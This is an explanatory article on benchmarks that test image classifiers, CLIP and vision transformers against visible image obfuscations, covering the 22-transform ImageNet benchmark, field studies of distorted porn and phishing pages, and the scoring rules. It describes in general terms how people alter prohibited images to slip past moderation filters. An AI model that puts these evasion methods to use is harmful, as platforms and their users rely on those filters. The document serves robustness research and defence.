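# Benchmarking image classifiers and vision models against adversarial image obfuscations

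## What image obfuscation is and why models are tested against it

An image obfuscation is a deliberate change to a picture that leaves its content recognisable to people but causes a computer vision model to make a mistake. The change may be obvious. Suppose someone lays a coloured pattern over a prohibited photograph before posting it to a platform. A moderator can see the prohibited scene behind the pattern, but the platform's automatic filter fails to flag the image, and the post goes up.

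Benchmarks of image obfuscation recreate this situation with harmless pictures of dogs, birds and the like, and count how often a model still names what people can see. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, built the main one, a set of 22 obfuscations, at Google and Google DeepMind. Their reason was practical. Platforms use image classifiers to keep offensive, dangerous or pirated material off their pages, and the people who post such material don't care whether a picture looks doctored as long as viewers can make it out. (In work on privacy, "obfuscation" also names the blurring of faces, where a model's failure is the aim.)

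### What the models do

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a number for each category it has learned. In most research models these numbers are probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the answer. A moderation filter typically has fewer categories and a cut-off. For example, the detector for sexual images that Yahoo released in 2016 gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. A picture that scores below 0.2 is probably safe, and one that scores above 0.8 probably isn't. An obfuscation succeeds against a research model when a wrong category gets a higher probability than the right one, and against a filter when the score drops below the cut-off.

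Many of the research models were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The most common version comes from a 2012 competition and has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, over 100 of which are dog breeds. Researchers like it because many vision models already use its categories, which lets them test dozens of existing models on altered ImageNet pictures without retraining. But the categories are mostly animals and everyday objects, so a benchmark built on ImageNet tests content moderation only indirectly.

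The models differ in how they process a picture. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture, layer after layer, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole shapes. The usual example is ResNet, a 2015 design whose shortcut connections between layers make very deep networks trainable. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and, from the first layer on, can combine information from any of them, however far apart.

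CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar numerical codes. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet's labels. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, usually by passing the output of an image network to a large language model. It has no fixed list of categories, so a tester asks it a question and reads the reply.

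### Corruptions, small-norm perturbations and obfuscations

Researchers tested classifiers on altered images for years before anyone built a benchmark of obfuscations. Most of those tests used two other kinds of alteration.

| Kind of change | Who makes it | May it be visible? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruption | Nobody on purpose: weather, cameras, file compression | Yes | What happens to pictures in ordinary use |
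| Small-norm perturbation | An adversary, usually by computation against a model | Usually not | A fixed cap on the size of the pixel change |
| Image obfuscation | An adversary, often with ordinary editing tools | Yes, even glaringly | People must still recognise the content |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of common corruptions. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. Every type can occur without anyone intending it, as when low light causes noise, camera movement causes motion blur, or ice forms on the lens. The natural score is therefore an average. For a classifier f, a picture x with correct label y, and a corruption c, corruption robustness is the expected value of P(f(c(x)) = y) over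 corruptions drawn roughly as often as they occur in the world.

Small-norm perturbations need a different score because someone is trying to cause the error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces interest in them to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly altered the pixels of a picture that a leading classifier had labeled correctly. The result typically looked the same to a person, but the classifier gave it a different label. An attacker with access to a model's internals can find such a change by computing a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error.

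The attacker adds a change δ to the picture and must keep its size, measured by an ℓp norm, within a cap. The ℓ∞ norm, for instance, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical cap on it is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest setting. The classifier f is robust on picture x if f(x + δ) equals the correct label y for every δ within the cap. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore call adversarial robustness a worst-case measure, whereas corruption robustness is an average-case one.

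Researchers have worked on robustness to capped perturbations for a decade, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved. They explain that the cap is a proxy for visual similarity, and that staying correct under it is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For example, brightening a photograph of a dog evenly by 20 steps changes it by two and a half times the usual cap, yet people would still see the dog. A model could pass every test under the cap and still fail on that picture.

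### Human recognition as the limit

Obfuscations have no cap on the size of the change to an image. Stimberg and colleagues define them as transformations that can fool classifiers while leaving the content intelligible to human observers, and they explicitly allow the alteration to be obvious. Five years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had made the same distinction between perturbations that a person cannot detect and those that only preserve the content. In the second case, the attacker may change the picture in any way that preserves its content. For example, a photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.

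Gilmer and colleagues' main example is a pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a refilmed screen as long as they can follow the fight, so they are in effect the pirate's accomplices. The researchers contrast this with someone who posts compromising pictures of another person on social media, where the people who see the pictures are neither accomplices nor targets. In both cases, the attacker gains nothing by hiding the alteration. The researchers concluded that most papers on defences against small perturbations studied games between attackers and defenders that were unrelated to any specific security concern.

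Removing the cap on the pixel norm makes the threat more realistic but the test harder to define. A computer can check the norm almost instantly, so an attack algorithm can search millions of candidate changes without exceeding the cap. No program can reliably check whether a person would still recognise the picture, because such a program would already be the robust classifier that researchers are trying to build.

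Whether a person can still recognize an altered picture also depends on who is looking, for how long, and what they have to decide. Gilmer and colleagues point out that small perturbations can fool people too, if they see the picture only briefly. And someone who can tell that a heavily altered picture shows a dog may not be able to tell whether it is a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier. To avoid this last problem, Stimberg and colleagues scored models on 16 super-classes, broad categories such as dog or bird that combine many of ImageNet's narrower classes. They then looked at 50 example pictures for each type of obfuscation and accepted the settings only if at most two were impossible to place in the right super-class.

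This check is reasonable but small. Two failures in 50 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a few of the errors counted against a model may be on pictures that people can't read either. This hardly matters when a model gets half the pictures wrong, but it would matter a good deal for a model with a nearly perfect score.

### Evidence that people do this

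Stimberg and colleagues write that their transforms resemble obfuscations they have seen attackers use against Google's image policy classifiers. Several of the researchers worked on Google's ads safety team, so they were in a position to know. But they give no counts, and outsiders can't inspect the cases, so their statement is better evidence for the choice of transforms than for any estimate of how common such obfuscations are.

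The best figures on how common obfuscation is come from an older paper, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 4,042,698 pictures between March and August 2018 from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo, and searched them for sexual images that advertisers had distorted to get past filters. Their software found 4,353, or about one picture in 930. In the comments on popular Weibo accounts, the rate was closer to one in 240. The practice was also organised. A single campaign on Tieba used 1,314 accounts and 1,325 of the images, nearly all of them variants of one original. The totals are approximate because, in a trial on 500 hand-labelled pictures, the software missed 38 of the 250 real cases and raised 21 false alarms.

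Yuan and colleagues ran four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on the 4,353 images they had found. All four missed 35.6% of the images, and the best detector, Yahoo's, caught 39.7%. These figures somewhat understate the detectors' performance because the study excluded distorted images that all four caught.

They also looked for small-norm perturbations by searching the collection for clean-looking pictures that had fooled every detector. They found none. To check that their software could detect such pictures, they used a published method to make 200 of them against Yahoo's model, and the software flagged 196. In this sample, at least, the advertisers were relying on distortions that anyone could see.

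It is less clear how far this applies to other places and years. Yuan and colleagues suggest that strict censorship gives advertisers on Chinese platforms an unusually strong reason to disguise sexual images. In a smaller check of about 80,000 pictures from popular tweets, they found only six cases, a rate about fourteen times lower. The detectors also date from 2018, but in *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) report that three current commercial moderation services still pass some images that have been altered in simple ways but that people can still recognise.

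A second line of evidence comes from phishing, where criminals imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use cheap, simple tactics because these work. The researchers first searched the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

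They then obtained the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to judge web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots to find 100 that might have been adversarial. The rest had confused the detector because they were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data, such as pages with a company's new logo. The researchers examined the 100 closely and found crude, visible changes, mostly to company names and logos, but no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

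Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain that no attacker used gradients, since a finished picture seldom reveals how it was made. In the slides for their conference talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-made small-norm perturbation would leave the detector confidently wrong, so the analysts would never have seen such a page. The logs are therefore good evidence that attackers use crude visible changes, but weaker evidence that they do not use subtle ones.

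The defences of large platforms give some further reason to expect attackers to use crude methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's anti-spam system as a funnel with four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, the third for suspicious patterns of activity, and only the last examines the content of a post. The first layer is likely to catch an attacker who tries to refine a picture by sending a classifier thousands of slightly different versions, and a user whose post Facebook blocks usually can't tell which layer blocked it. An attacker who visibly alters a picture once in an image editor doesn't need that feedback.

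The funnel also limits how much a benchmark score can show about a platform, because a benchmark tests only the content classifier. The classifier is still needed for posts that the other layers cannot catch. Nudity and hate speech often come from ordinary people with genuine accounts and normal habits, so the first three layers find nothing suspicious, and the outcome depends on whether the classifier recognises the picture.

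## How the ImageNet-based benchmark makes its obfuscated images

Stimberg and colleagues built their benchmark by altering photographs from the 2012 version of ImageNet in 22 ways. ImageNet's test images come without labels, so the researchers tested models on the 50,000 validation images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done for ImageNet-C. They also altered the training images so that others could train models on obfuscated images, and set aside 10,000 of these for checking a model during training.

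ImageNet photographs vary in size, and stripes of a given width look coarse on a small picture and fine on a large one. The researchers therefore first cropped each photograph to its centre and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. No obfuscation changes this size. If one shrinks the photograph, something else fills the rest of the square. The researchers cropped the unaltered pictures in the same way. They expected this to make the models they trained themselves a little less accurate, because people usually train classifiers on random crops of each photograph, and a picture that is already small leaves less to crop from.

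Each obfuscation has a few adjustable parameters, such as the angle of a rotation or the width of a stripe. The researchers set a range for each parameter and drew a value from it at random for every picture, partly to keep models from learning one exact version of each pattern.

Google DeepMind's *Image Obfuscation Benchmark*, the project's code repository, offers a fixed set of JPEG files, with one clean and 22 obfuscated versions of every picture. Each file comes with its label and the parameter values used to make it. The test pictures take up about 32 gigabytes and the training pictures about 800. Because everyone tests on the same files, a model can't score higher than another just because its images were obfuscated with milder parameters.

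### The five groups

The researchers sort the obfuscations into five groups, though they call the grouping very loose. Models may train on 19 of the 22 obfuscations. The other three, the hold-outs, test whether robustness carries over to obfuscations a model has not trained on.

| Group | Obfuscations | Main effect on visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | ColorNoiseBlocks, Halftoning, InvertLines, LowContrastTriangles (hold-out) | Colour, contrast or fine texture becomes unreliable |
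| Transformations | LineShift, PerspectiveTransform, RotateBlocks, RotateImage, SwirlWarp, WavyColorWarp | Outlines bend or break, and parts change position |
| Compositions | BackgroundBlurComposition, HighContrastBorder, PhotoComposition, PerspectiveComposition (hold-out) | The object shrinks and gets new surroundings |
| Overlays | IconOverlay, ImageOverlay, Interleave, TextOverlay, ColorPatternOverlay (hold-out) | Other shapes or objects compete with the real one |
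| Machine-learning-based | AdversarialPatches, StyleTransfer, Texturize | Texture and colour change, or misleading patterns appear |

Halftoning, one of the colour changes, redraws a picture much as a newspaper prints one, using dots, squares, zigzag lines or scattered pixels that follow the brightness of each small block. In a photo of a dog, the texture of the fur disappears, but the dog's outline and rough colouring remain. InvertLines divides the picture into stripes and turns every other stripe into a colour negative. The outlines remain, but colour no longer reliably helps identify the object, and the stripes add edges that don't belong to any object.

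The transformations mostly move pixels. RotateImage turns the whole picture, and SwirlWarp twists it around a point, which bends the outlines. RotateBlocks cuts the picture into squares and rearranges the four quarters of each one. In a picture of a bird, the feathers inside a quarter look the same, but the bird's outline is broken up and its beak may be in the wrong place. A model that relies on overall shape would therefore have more trouble recognising the bird than one that relies on texture.

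In a composition, the photograph usually fills only part of the square image. PhotoComposition shrinks it and places it at a random spot on one of ten unrelated photographs, so the object is small, often off-centre and surrounded by other things. BackgroundBlurComposition uses a blurred copy of the same photograph as the background, which changes the object's size and sometimes its proportions but adds no new objects. HighContrastBorder fades the photograph and frames it with random pixels, so the strongest contrasts are in the frame.

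Overlays place images or text over the photograph. ImageOverlay blends in a second, partly transparent photograph, IconOverlay adds a grid of small icons, and TextOverlay repeats a phrase across the picture. The original colours and outlines are still partly visible, but a model has to separate them from the overlay.

Two of the machine-learning-based obfuscations, StyleTransfer and Texturize, use a neural network to repaint one picture in the style of another. StyleTransfer takes the style from one of seven classical paintings, and Texturize takes it from one of ten photographs of textures. Both largely replace the original texture but keep the main shapes. They test a weakness discussed in earlier work that Stimberg and colleagues cite, which is that convolutional networks tend to rely too much on texture. AdversarialPatches shrinks the photograph and puts a patch over its corners. Other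 researchers had already computed these patches to mislead classifiers, so the benchmark's makers did not need to compute new ones for each model they tested.

Several of these obfuscations add other pictures to the image, which could make the scoring unfair. If someone laid a photograph of a car over one of a dog, "car" would be a reasonable answer, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The researchers therefore made sure that the added pictures contain nothing from the 16 super-classes on which they score models, which cover 207 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The added pictures may still show objects from the other 793, which can distract a model without giving the image a second correct answer.

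### How the researchers set the strength

To make the obfuscations hard for models, Stimberg and colleagues looked for the strongest settings that still left the images recognizable to people. They began with a grid search, trying every combination of a few candidate values for each parameter. For example, two parameters with five candidate values each would give 25 combinations. They then ran a single classifier on the resulting images and picked the combination that gave the lowest accuracy.

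That classifier was a version of Big Transfer, a family of large ResNets from Google. It had been trained first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000-category ImageNet.

The researchers then checked the images by eye, allowing up to two failures in 50. If more failed, they switched to settings that hurt the classifier less and checked again, until the settings passed. Finally, they chose a range of values around the passing settings, aiming for one wide enough to give some variety but narrow enough to keep accuracy roughly the same throughout.

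Because of this last step, many pictures in the dataset have slightly different settings from those the researchers checked by eye. The paper doesn't describe a second check on the finished ranges. The researchers acknowledge that some pictures are inevitably altered beyond recognition, and they point out that even the original ImageNet contains wrong labels and photographs that people fail to identify.

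### What tuning on one model does to comparisons

Choosing settings based on one model's failures can make that model look worse than others. Suppose two models are equally robust on average, but narrow stripes confuse model A and wide stripes confuse model B. A grid search on model A would lead to narrow stripes, so model B would look more robust in the benchmark.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured a similar effect in language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four sets of English test questions. Stronger filters generally left questions that were harder for all the models. But when a model was tested on questions that its own pretrained version had filtered, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The rankings also became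 less stable overall, partly because many models scored close to chance on the hardest questions.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models in a panel can answer. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points when the panel had eight models, but by only 0.4 points when it had 96. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's models outside the panel also scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel, relative to similar models from other families.

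The penalty in the image benchmark is probably smaller than a single-model filter would produce. A filter is applied to each question separately, so the questions it keeps can reflect a model's individual mistakes. The grid search chose settings for a whole type of obfuscation, and the researchers then kept every picture, including those that the Big Transfer model got right. Only a weakness that affected many pictures could have influenced the choice of settings.

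*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) also provides evidence that pictures selected against one vision model are hard for others. It introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers had failed to recognise. Other models, which were not used to select the photographs, also reliably misclassified them. The obfuscations are therefore likely to be hard for models in general, though not necessarily equally hard for every model.

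The results of Stimberg and colleagues show no clear sign that the tuning hurt the model they tuned on in particular. That model classified 22.7% of the images correctly under all three hold-outs. A smaller model from the same family, with the same kind of training and almost the same accuracy on clean images, scored 22.6%. Averaged over all 22 obfuscations, the two models' accuracies differ by only 0.2 points. The comparison is rough because larger models in the family usually do better, so the tuning may still have slightly lowered the larger model's accuracy.

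The tuning may still have lowered the scores of the whole Big Transfer family, whose members probably share many weaknesses. The best vision transformer, ViT-B8, scored 61.9%, about 39 points more than the model used for tuning, and tuning is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The older ResNet and Inception models were not used for tuning either, yet none of them scored above 8.4%. But if a vision transformer beat a Big Transfer model by only two or three points on some obfuscation, the choice of settings could easily be the reason. Testing this would require repeating the grid search on a vision transformer and checking whether the order of the models changed.

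### The three hold-outs

ColorPatternOverlay turns the photograph grey and covers it with one of nine patterns in one of nine colours, which adds a strong false texture. LowContrastTriangles uses triangles to divide the photograph into three areas and reduces the contrast in each by a different amount. The real outlines fade, and new edges appear where the areas meet. PerspectiveComposition fits the photograph into a scene, for example on a phone screen or in a window pane, and tilts it to match. The object becomes smaller and distorted, and part of the scene may cover it.

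Stimberg and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these hold-out obfuscations. First, they span several groups. ColorPatternOverlay, for example, is both an overlay and a colour change. Second, they combine ideas from the training obfuscations. PerspectiveComposition is roughly PhotoComposition combined with PerspectiveTransform, which tilts a picture on a black background. Third, they are hard for several kinds of model. LowContrastTriangles was the hardest of all for the ResNet models, and PerspectiveComposition was the hardest for Big Transfer, the vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The hold-outs are therefore not a random sample of the 22, which affects how well their scores represent obfuscations in general.

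The hold-outs are a limited test of how a model handles unfamiliar obfuscations. A model trained on the other 19 has already seen tilted pictures and pictures set into other photographs, so only the combination is new in PerspectiveComposition. An attacker on a real platform might invent something much less like the training examples. PerspectiveComposition does use 14 background photographs that appear nowhere else in the benchmark, so a model can't succeed by having learned to ignore those particular scenes.

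Google DeepMind provides training images for all 22 obfuscations, so the held-out ones stay out of training only if researchers follow the rule. A high score means little unless researchers also report what they trained the model on.

### What a precomputed dataset leaves out

Stimberg and colleagues wanted to compute the benchmark once and let anyone reuse it, so they left out every alteration that depends on a model's output. Each test image has one random version of each obfuscation, whereas an attacker could try several versions and keep whichever one worked. A model's score on the benchmark is therefore likely to be higher than its accuracy against such an attacker.

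The obfuscations also don't depend on what is in the picture. The same kind of pattern goes over a close-up of a clock and a distant boat, although it may hide much more of one than the other. The researchers suggest that later work could adapt the obfuscation to the content, for instance by treating pictures of people differently from pictures of objects. People who disguise prohibited images can already do this by hand.

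Another limit is that ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a chair. If an obfuscation makes the dog harder to see, a model may label the photograph "chair", and the benchmark will count this as a mistake. The precaution about overlaid pictures doesn't prevent this, because the second object was in the original photograph. Stimberg and colleagues suggest obfuscating datasets with several labels per picture, or testing other tasks, such as finding similar images or marking the outline of each object.

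### Why the code is not public

Google DeepMind published the obfuscated pictures and the code for scoring a model on them, but not the code that creates the obfuscations. Stimberg and colleagues were concerned that people could use the obfuscation code to get harmful images past automatic filters. They add that they tuned the obfuscations for ImageNet pictures of one size, so anyone using them on other images would have to write new code and tune it again.

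Withholding the code mainly makes it harder to produce obfuscated images in bulk. The researchers don't claim that it keeps the methods secret. They describe every obfuscation in words in their paper, note that standard image editors can already make changes of this kind, and cite earlier studies in which simple transformations got past commercial image classifiers. They think a public benchmark does far more good than harm.

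However, the decision makes it harder for other teams to apply the same obfuscations to photographs that resemble those on a real platform, or to images larger than 224 by 224 pixels. They also can't easily repeat the grid search on a different model, which they would need to do to settle whether tuning on Big Transfer favoured other designs.

### AugLy, an earlier collection of edits

A year earlier, Meta had made the opposite choice with *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022), an open-source library of more than 100 ways to alter images, video, sound and text, based on what people do to material on social media. Its 34 image edits include ordinary ones such as rotation and blur, but also meme-style captions, emojis, and a frame that makes a picture look like a screenshot of a post. The three established image libraries that Papakipos and Bitton compared with AugLy had no overlays of this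 kind. Most people who make such edits aren't trying to fool anything, but Papakipos and Bitton point out that a detector of violent images still has to work on images edited this way.

They demonstrated the library with a small test of three ImageNet classifiers: VGG16, ResNet-152 and the more recent EfficientNet-L2. They took 250 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and measured each model's top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct category is among the model's five best guesses. Then they applied one edit at a time and recorded how much this accuracy changed. They chose settings that made each edit very noticeable but left the content recognisable. Unlike Stimberg and colleagues, they did not report searching for the most damaging settings or checking a fixed number of pictures by eye.

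VGG16 and ResNet-152 lost accuracy on edits of all kinds. EfficientNet-L2 lost much less, except on blur and random noise. The results were similar on 250 pictures from ImageNet V2, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check whether models were overfitted to the original.

Papakipos and Bitton attribute the pattern to the alterations each model saw in training. VGG16 and ResNet-152 trained on only a few, such as cropping, mirroring and colour shifts. EfficientNet-L2 trained on many more, including black rectangles that cover part of a picture much as an overlay does. None of the three trained on blur or noise. The explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the models also differ in age, size and design. With only 250 pictures, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so small differences between edits may be due to chance.

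## How a model's score is calculated

The AugLy test gave a separate result for every edit. Stimberg and colleagues reduce a model's performance to one main figure, its worst-case accuracy on the three hold-out obfuscations. They calculate it in seven steps, shown here for a photograph of a beagle:

1. Load ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, including the beagle.
2. Drop every photograph whose label belongs to none of the 16 super-classes. This leaves 207 classes with 50 photographs each, or 10,350 in all. The beagle stays because it is a dog.
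3. Obfuscate each photograph in three ways. The beagle now appears behind a coloured pattern, with its contrast reduced in triangles, and tilted inside another scene.
4. Run the model on each version and record its probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
5. For each version, average the probabilities of the classes within each super-class.
6. Count the photograph as correct only if "dog" has the highest average in all three versions.
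7. Average the results over all photographs, weighted so that every super-class counts equally.

### Sixteen categories instead of 1,000

The 16 super-classes come from experiments that compared people with neural networks. People looked at a distorted picture and clicked on one of 16 categories. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which reports some of these experiments, explains that volunteers can't reasonably choose among 1,000 classes but can easily tell dogs from cats, airplanes, chairs and boats. Psychologists call such groups basic or entry-level categories.

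*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) describes how researchers chose the 16 categories. They started with the 91 everyday categories of MS COCO, another image collection. They then matched ImageNet's classes to these using WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They kept the 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough pictures.

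The resulting super-classes differ greatly in size. Dogs have 109 ImageNet classes and birds 49, but airplanes, cleavers and rotisseries have only one each. Some ImageNet classes belong to no super-class. The one for cars contains only station wagons, convertibles and sports cars, which leaves out jeeps and taxis, and the one for dogs leaves out Chihuahuas and Dalmatians. The benchmark doesn't use photographs of the omitted classes and ignores any probability that a model gives them, so a model that mistakes an obfuscated terrier for a Dalmatian gets no credit for recognising a dog.

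Ignoring the other 793 classes also turns the test into a forced choice. A model that gives its highest probability to "teapot" for a picture of a beagle is still marked correct if dogs have the highest average among the 16 super-classes. A filter on a real platform doesn't have this advantage, because most of the pictures it processes belong to none of its target categories.

An alternative would be to retrain each model's final layer to choose among the 16 categories directly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* argues against this because training requires many choices, such as the learning rate, that could favour some models over others. In ShuffleNet, a small network, retraining that layer would replace more than half of the parameters. Merging the classes only when scoring avoids retraining.

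### Averaging the probabilities

Let p(c | x) be the probability that a model gives to ImageNet class c for picture x, and let n(S) be the number of ImageNet classes in super-class S. The score of the super-class is then

score(S | x) = (1 / n(S)) × Σ p(c | x), summed over all classes c in S.

The super-class with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

This rule can select a super-class that received much less total probability than another. Suppose that, for the image of the beagle behind the coloured pattern, a model assigns a total of 0.60 to the 109 dog classes, 0.02 to "airliner", and the remaining 0.38 to classes outside the 16 super-classes. The dog classes average 0.60 / 109 = 0.0055. The airplane super-class has only one member, so its average is 0.02. The model's answer is therefore "airplane", although the dog classes received 30 times as much probability in total.

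The rule makes sense because the categories were not equally common in training. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so the training set contains about 109 images of these dogs for every image of an airliner. Without a picture to go on, the model should therefore assign a dog 109 times the probability of an airliner. Given the obfuscated beagle, it assigns a dog only 30 times the probability, so the picture has shifted its estimate towards the airliner by a factor of about 3.6. If dogs and airplanes had been equally common in training, "airplane" would be the better answer.

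Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let p(c) be how common class c was in training and q(c) how common we assume it to be in the test. If the pictures within each class look the same in both, then

q(c | x) ∝ p(c | x) × q(c) / p(c),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In training, p(c) was about 1/1,000 for every class. In the test, each super-class has a share of 1/16, divided equally among its members, so q(c) = 1 / (16 × n(S)). For the 793 unused classes, q(c) is zero. Adding up the members of a super-class gives

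q(S | x) ∝ (1,000 / 16) × (1 / n(S)) × Σ p(c | x).

The factor 1,000 / 16 is the same for every super-class, so the one with the highest average wins. In the beagle example, the corrected probabilities are 78% for "airplane" and 22% for "dog".

Researchers have also used simpler rules. In the 2017 comparison with people, the single most probable class among those in the 16 categories decided the answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) added up the probabilities within each broad category. The three rules can disagree about the same picture, as the beagle example shows:

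| How the model divides 0.60 among dogs (with 0.02 on "airliner") | Most probable class | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 109 classes | Airplane | Dog | Airplane |
| All of it on "beagle" | Dog | Dog | Airplane |

The second row shows that averaging makes it hard for large super-classes to win. The model gets the picture wrong even though it gives "beagle" a probability of 0.60. Once "airliner" has more than 1/110 of the total probability, or about 0.9%, the dog super-class can't win even if it gets all the rest.

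The derivation also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, which is doubtful for pictures unlike any in its training data. It fits CLIP less well than the other models, because CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes. To test CLIP, Stimberg and colleagues compared each picture with 80 phrasings for every class. There is no particular reason to think this procedure favours dogs over airliners by 109 to 1, so dividing by the number of classes may correct for a bias that CLIP doesn't have.

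### Giving every super-class equal weight

Dogs make up 109 of the 207 classes and therefore almost 53% of the photographs. Without weighting, a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%, and one that recognised only dogs and birds would score over 76%. Stimberg and colleagues prevent this by calculating accuracy separately for each super-class and averaging the 16 results:

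accuracy = (1 / 16) × Σ (correct photographs in S / all photographs in S), summed over the 16 super-classes S.

A model that answers "dog" every time now scores 1/16, or 6.25%. The drawback is that some photographs count far more than others. There are 50 photographs of airplanes and 5,450 of dogs, so each airplane photograph counts as much as 109 dog photographs.

Weighting raises the best CLIP model's worst-case accuracy from 28.8% to 55.5%. Stimberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the model does badly on one of the biggest super-classes. The two figures support this, because given the sizes of the super-classes, they imply that the model recognised at most about 39% of the dogs under all three hold-outs. If it did equally well on each of the other 15 super-classes, the figure for dogs would be about 2%.

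The averaging rule may be partly responsible, since it makes "dog" hard to predict for any model that leaves a little probability on single-class categories. CLIP also scored 88.0% on unaltered pictures, while the best model from each of the other four groups scored at least 97.0%, according to Stimberg and colleagues, which hints at a problem unrelated to obfuscation. Scoring CLIP again with sums instead of averages would show how much the rule matters.

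The unweighted 28.8% is hard to interpret for another reason. The averaging rule assumes that all super-classes are equally common, but without weighting, more than half of the photographs show dogs. If we repeat the derivation with 207 equally common classes, the best rule is the sum. To measure accuracy on this dog-heavy collection, a scorer should therefore have replaced the average with the sum as well as removing the weighting, and CLIP might then have done considerably better.

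Stimberg and colleagues found that results were generally noisier without weighting, for example across five ResNet-50 models that differed only in their random starting values. But weighting increases another kind of noise, because it makes the score depend more on a few photographs. Airplanes, cleavers and rotisseries together have only 150 photographs but determine 3/16 of the score. For a model that gets 60% right in every super-class, the margin of error from the choice of photographs is about 2 points either way with weighting and about 1 point without. A two-point difference between models could easily be chance.

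### Worst-case accuracy

An adversary can try several obfuscations and needs only one to work. To simulate this, Stimberg and colleagues count a photograph as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 1 when the model is right about that version and 0 when it is wrong, the photograph's result is

r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

Worst-case accuracy is the weighted average of r over all photographs. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of photographs for which at least one of the three obfuscations works, which is close to the attack success rate that tests of moderation services report.

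Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all three obfuscations, so it can be lower than any of the three individual accuracies. If a model gets 80 of 100 equally weighted photographs right under each obfuscation, the average and the lowest of its three accuracies are both 80%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 80% if it fails on the same 20 photographs every time. If it fails on a different 20 each time, 60 photographs have one failure each, and its worst-case accuracy is 40%. If failures under one obfuscation are independent of failures under the others, its expected worst-case accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%.

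More generally, if the three accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃, worst-case accuracy is at most the lowest of them and at least a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2 (or zero, if that is negative). The table applies these limits to the best model from each of the five groups that Stimberg and colleagues tested. The first three columns of figures and the last are their results, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

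| Model | ColorPatternOverlay | LowContrastTriangles | PerspectiveComposition | Possible range | If independent | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet V2 | 62.8% | 22.6% | 38.4% | 0–22.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Big Transfer ResNet-152x4 | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 0–48.9% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 29.1–70.1% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| ViT-B8 | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 47.4–71.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
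| CLIP ViT-L14 | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 29.6–70.6% | 44.6% | 55.5% |

All five models did better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures tend to fall on the same photographs. Some photographs may be hard to recognise under any obfuscation, for instance because the object is small. Part of the overlap may also come from whole super-classes that a model classifies poorly, as CLIP seems to do with dogs.

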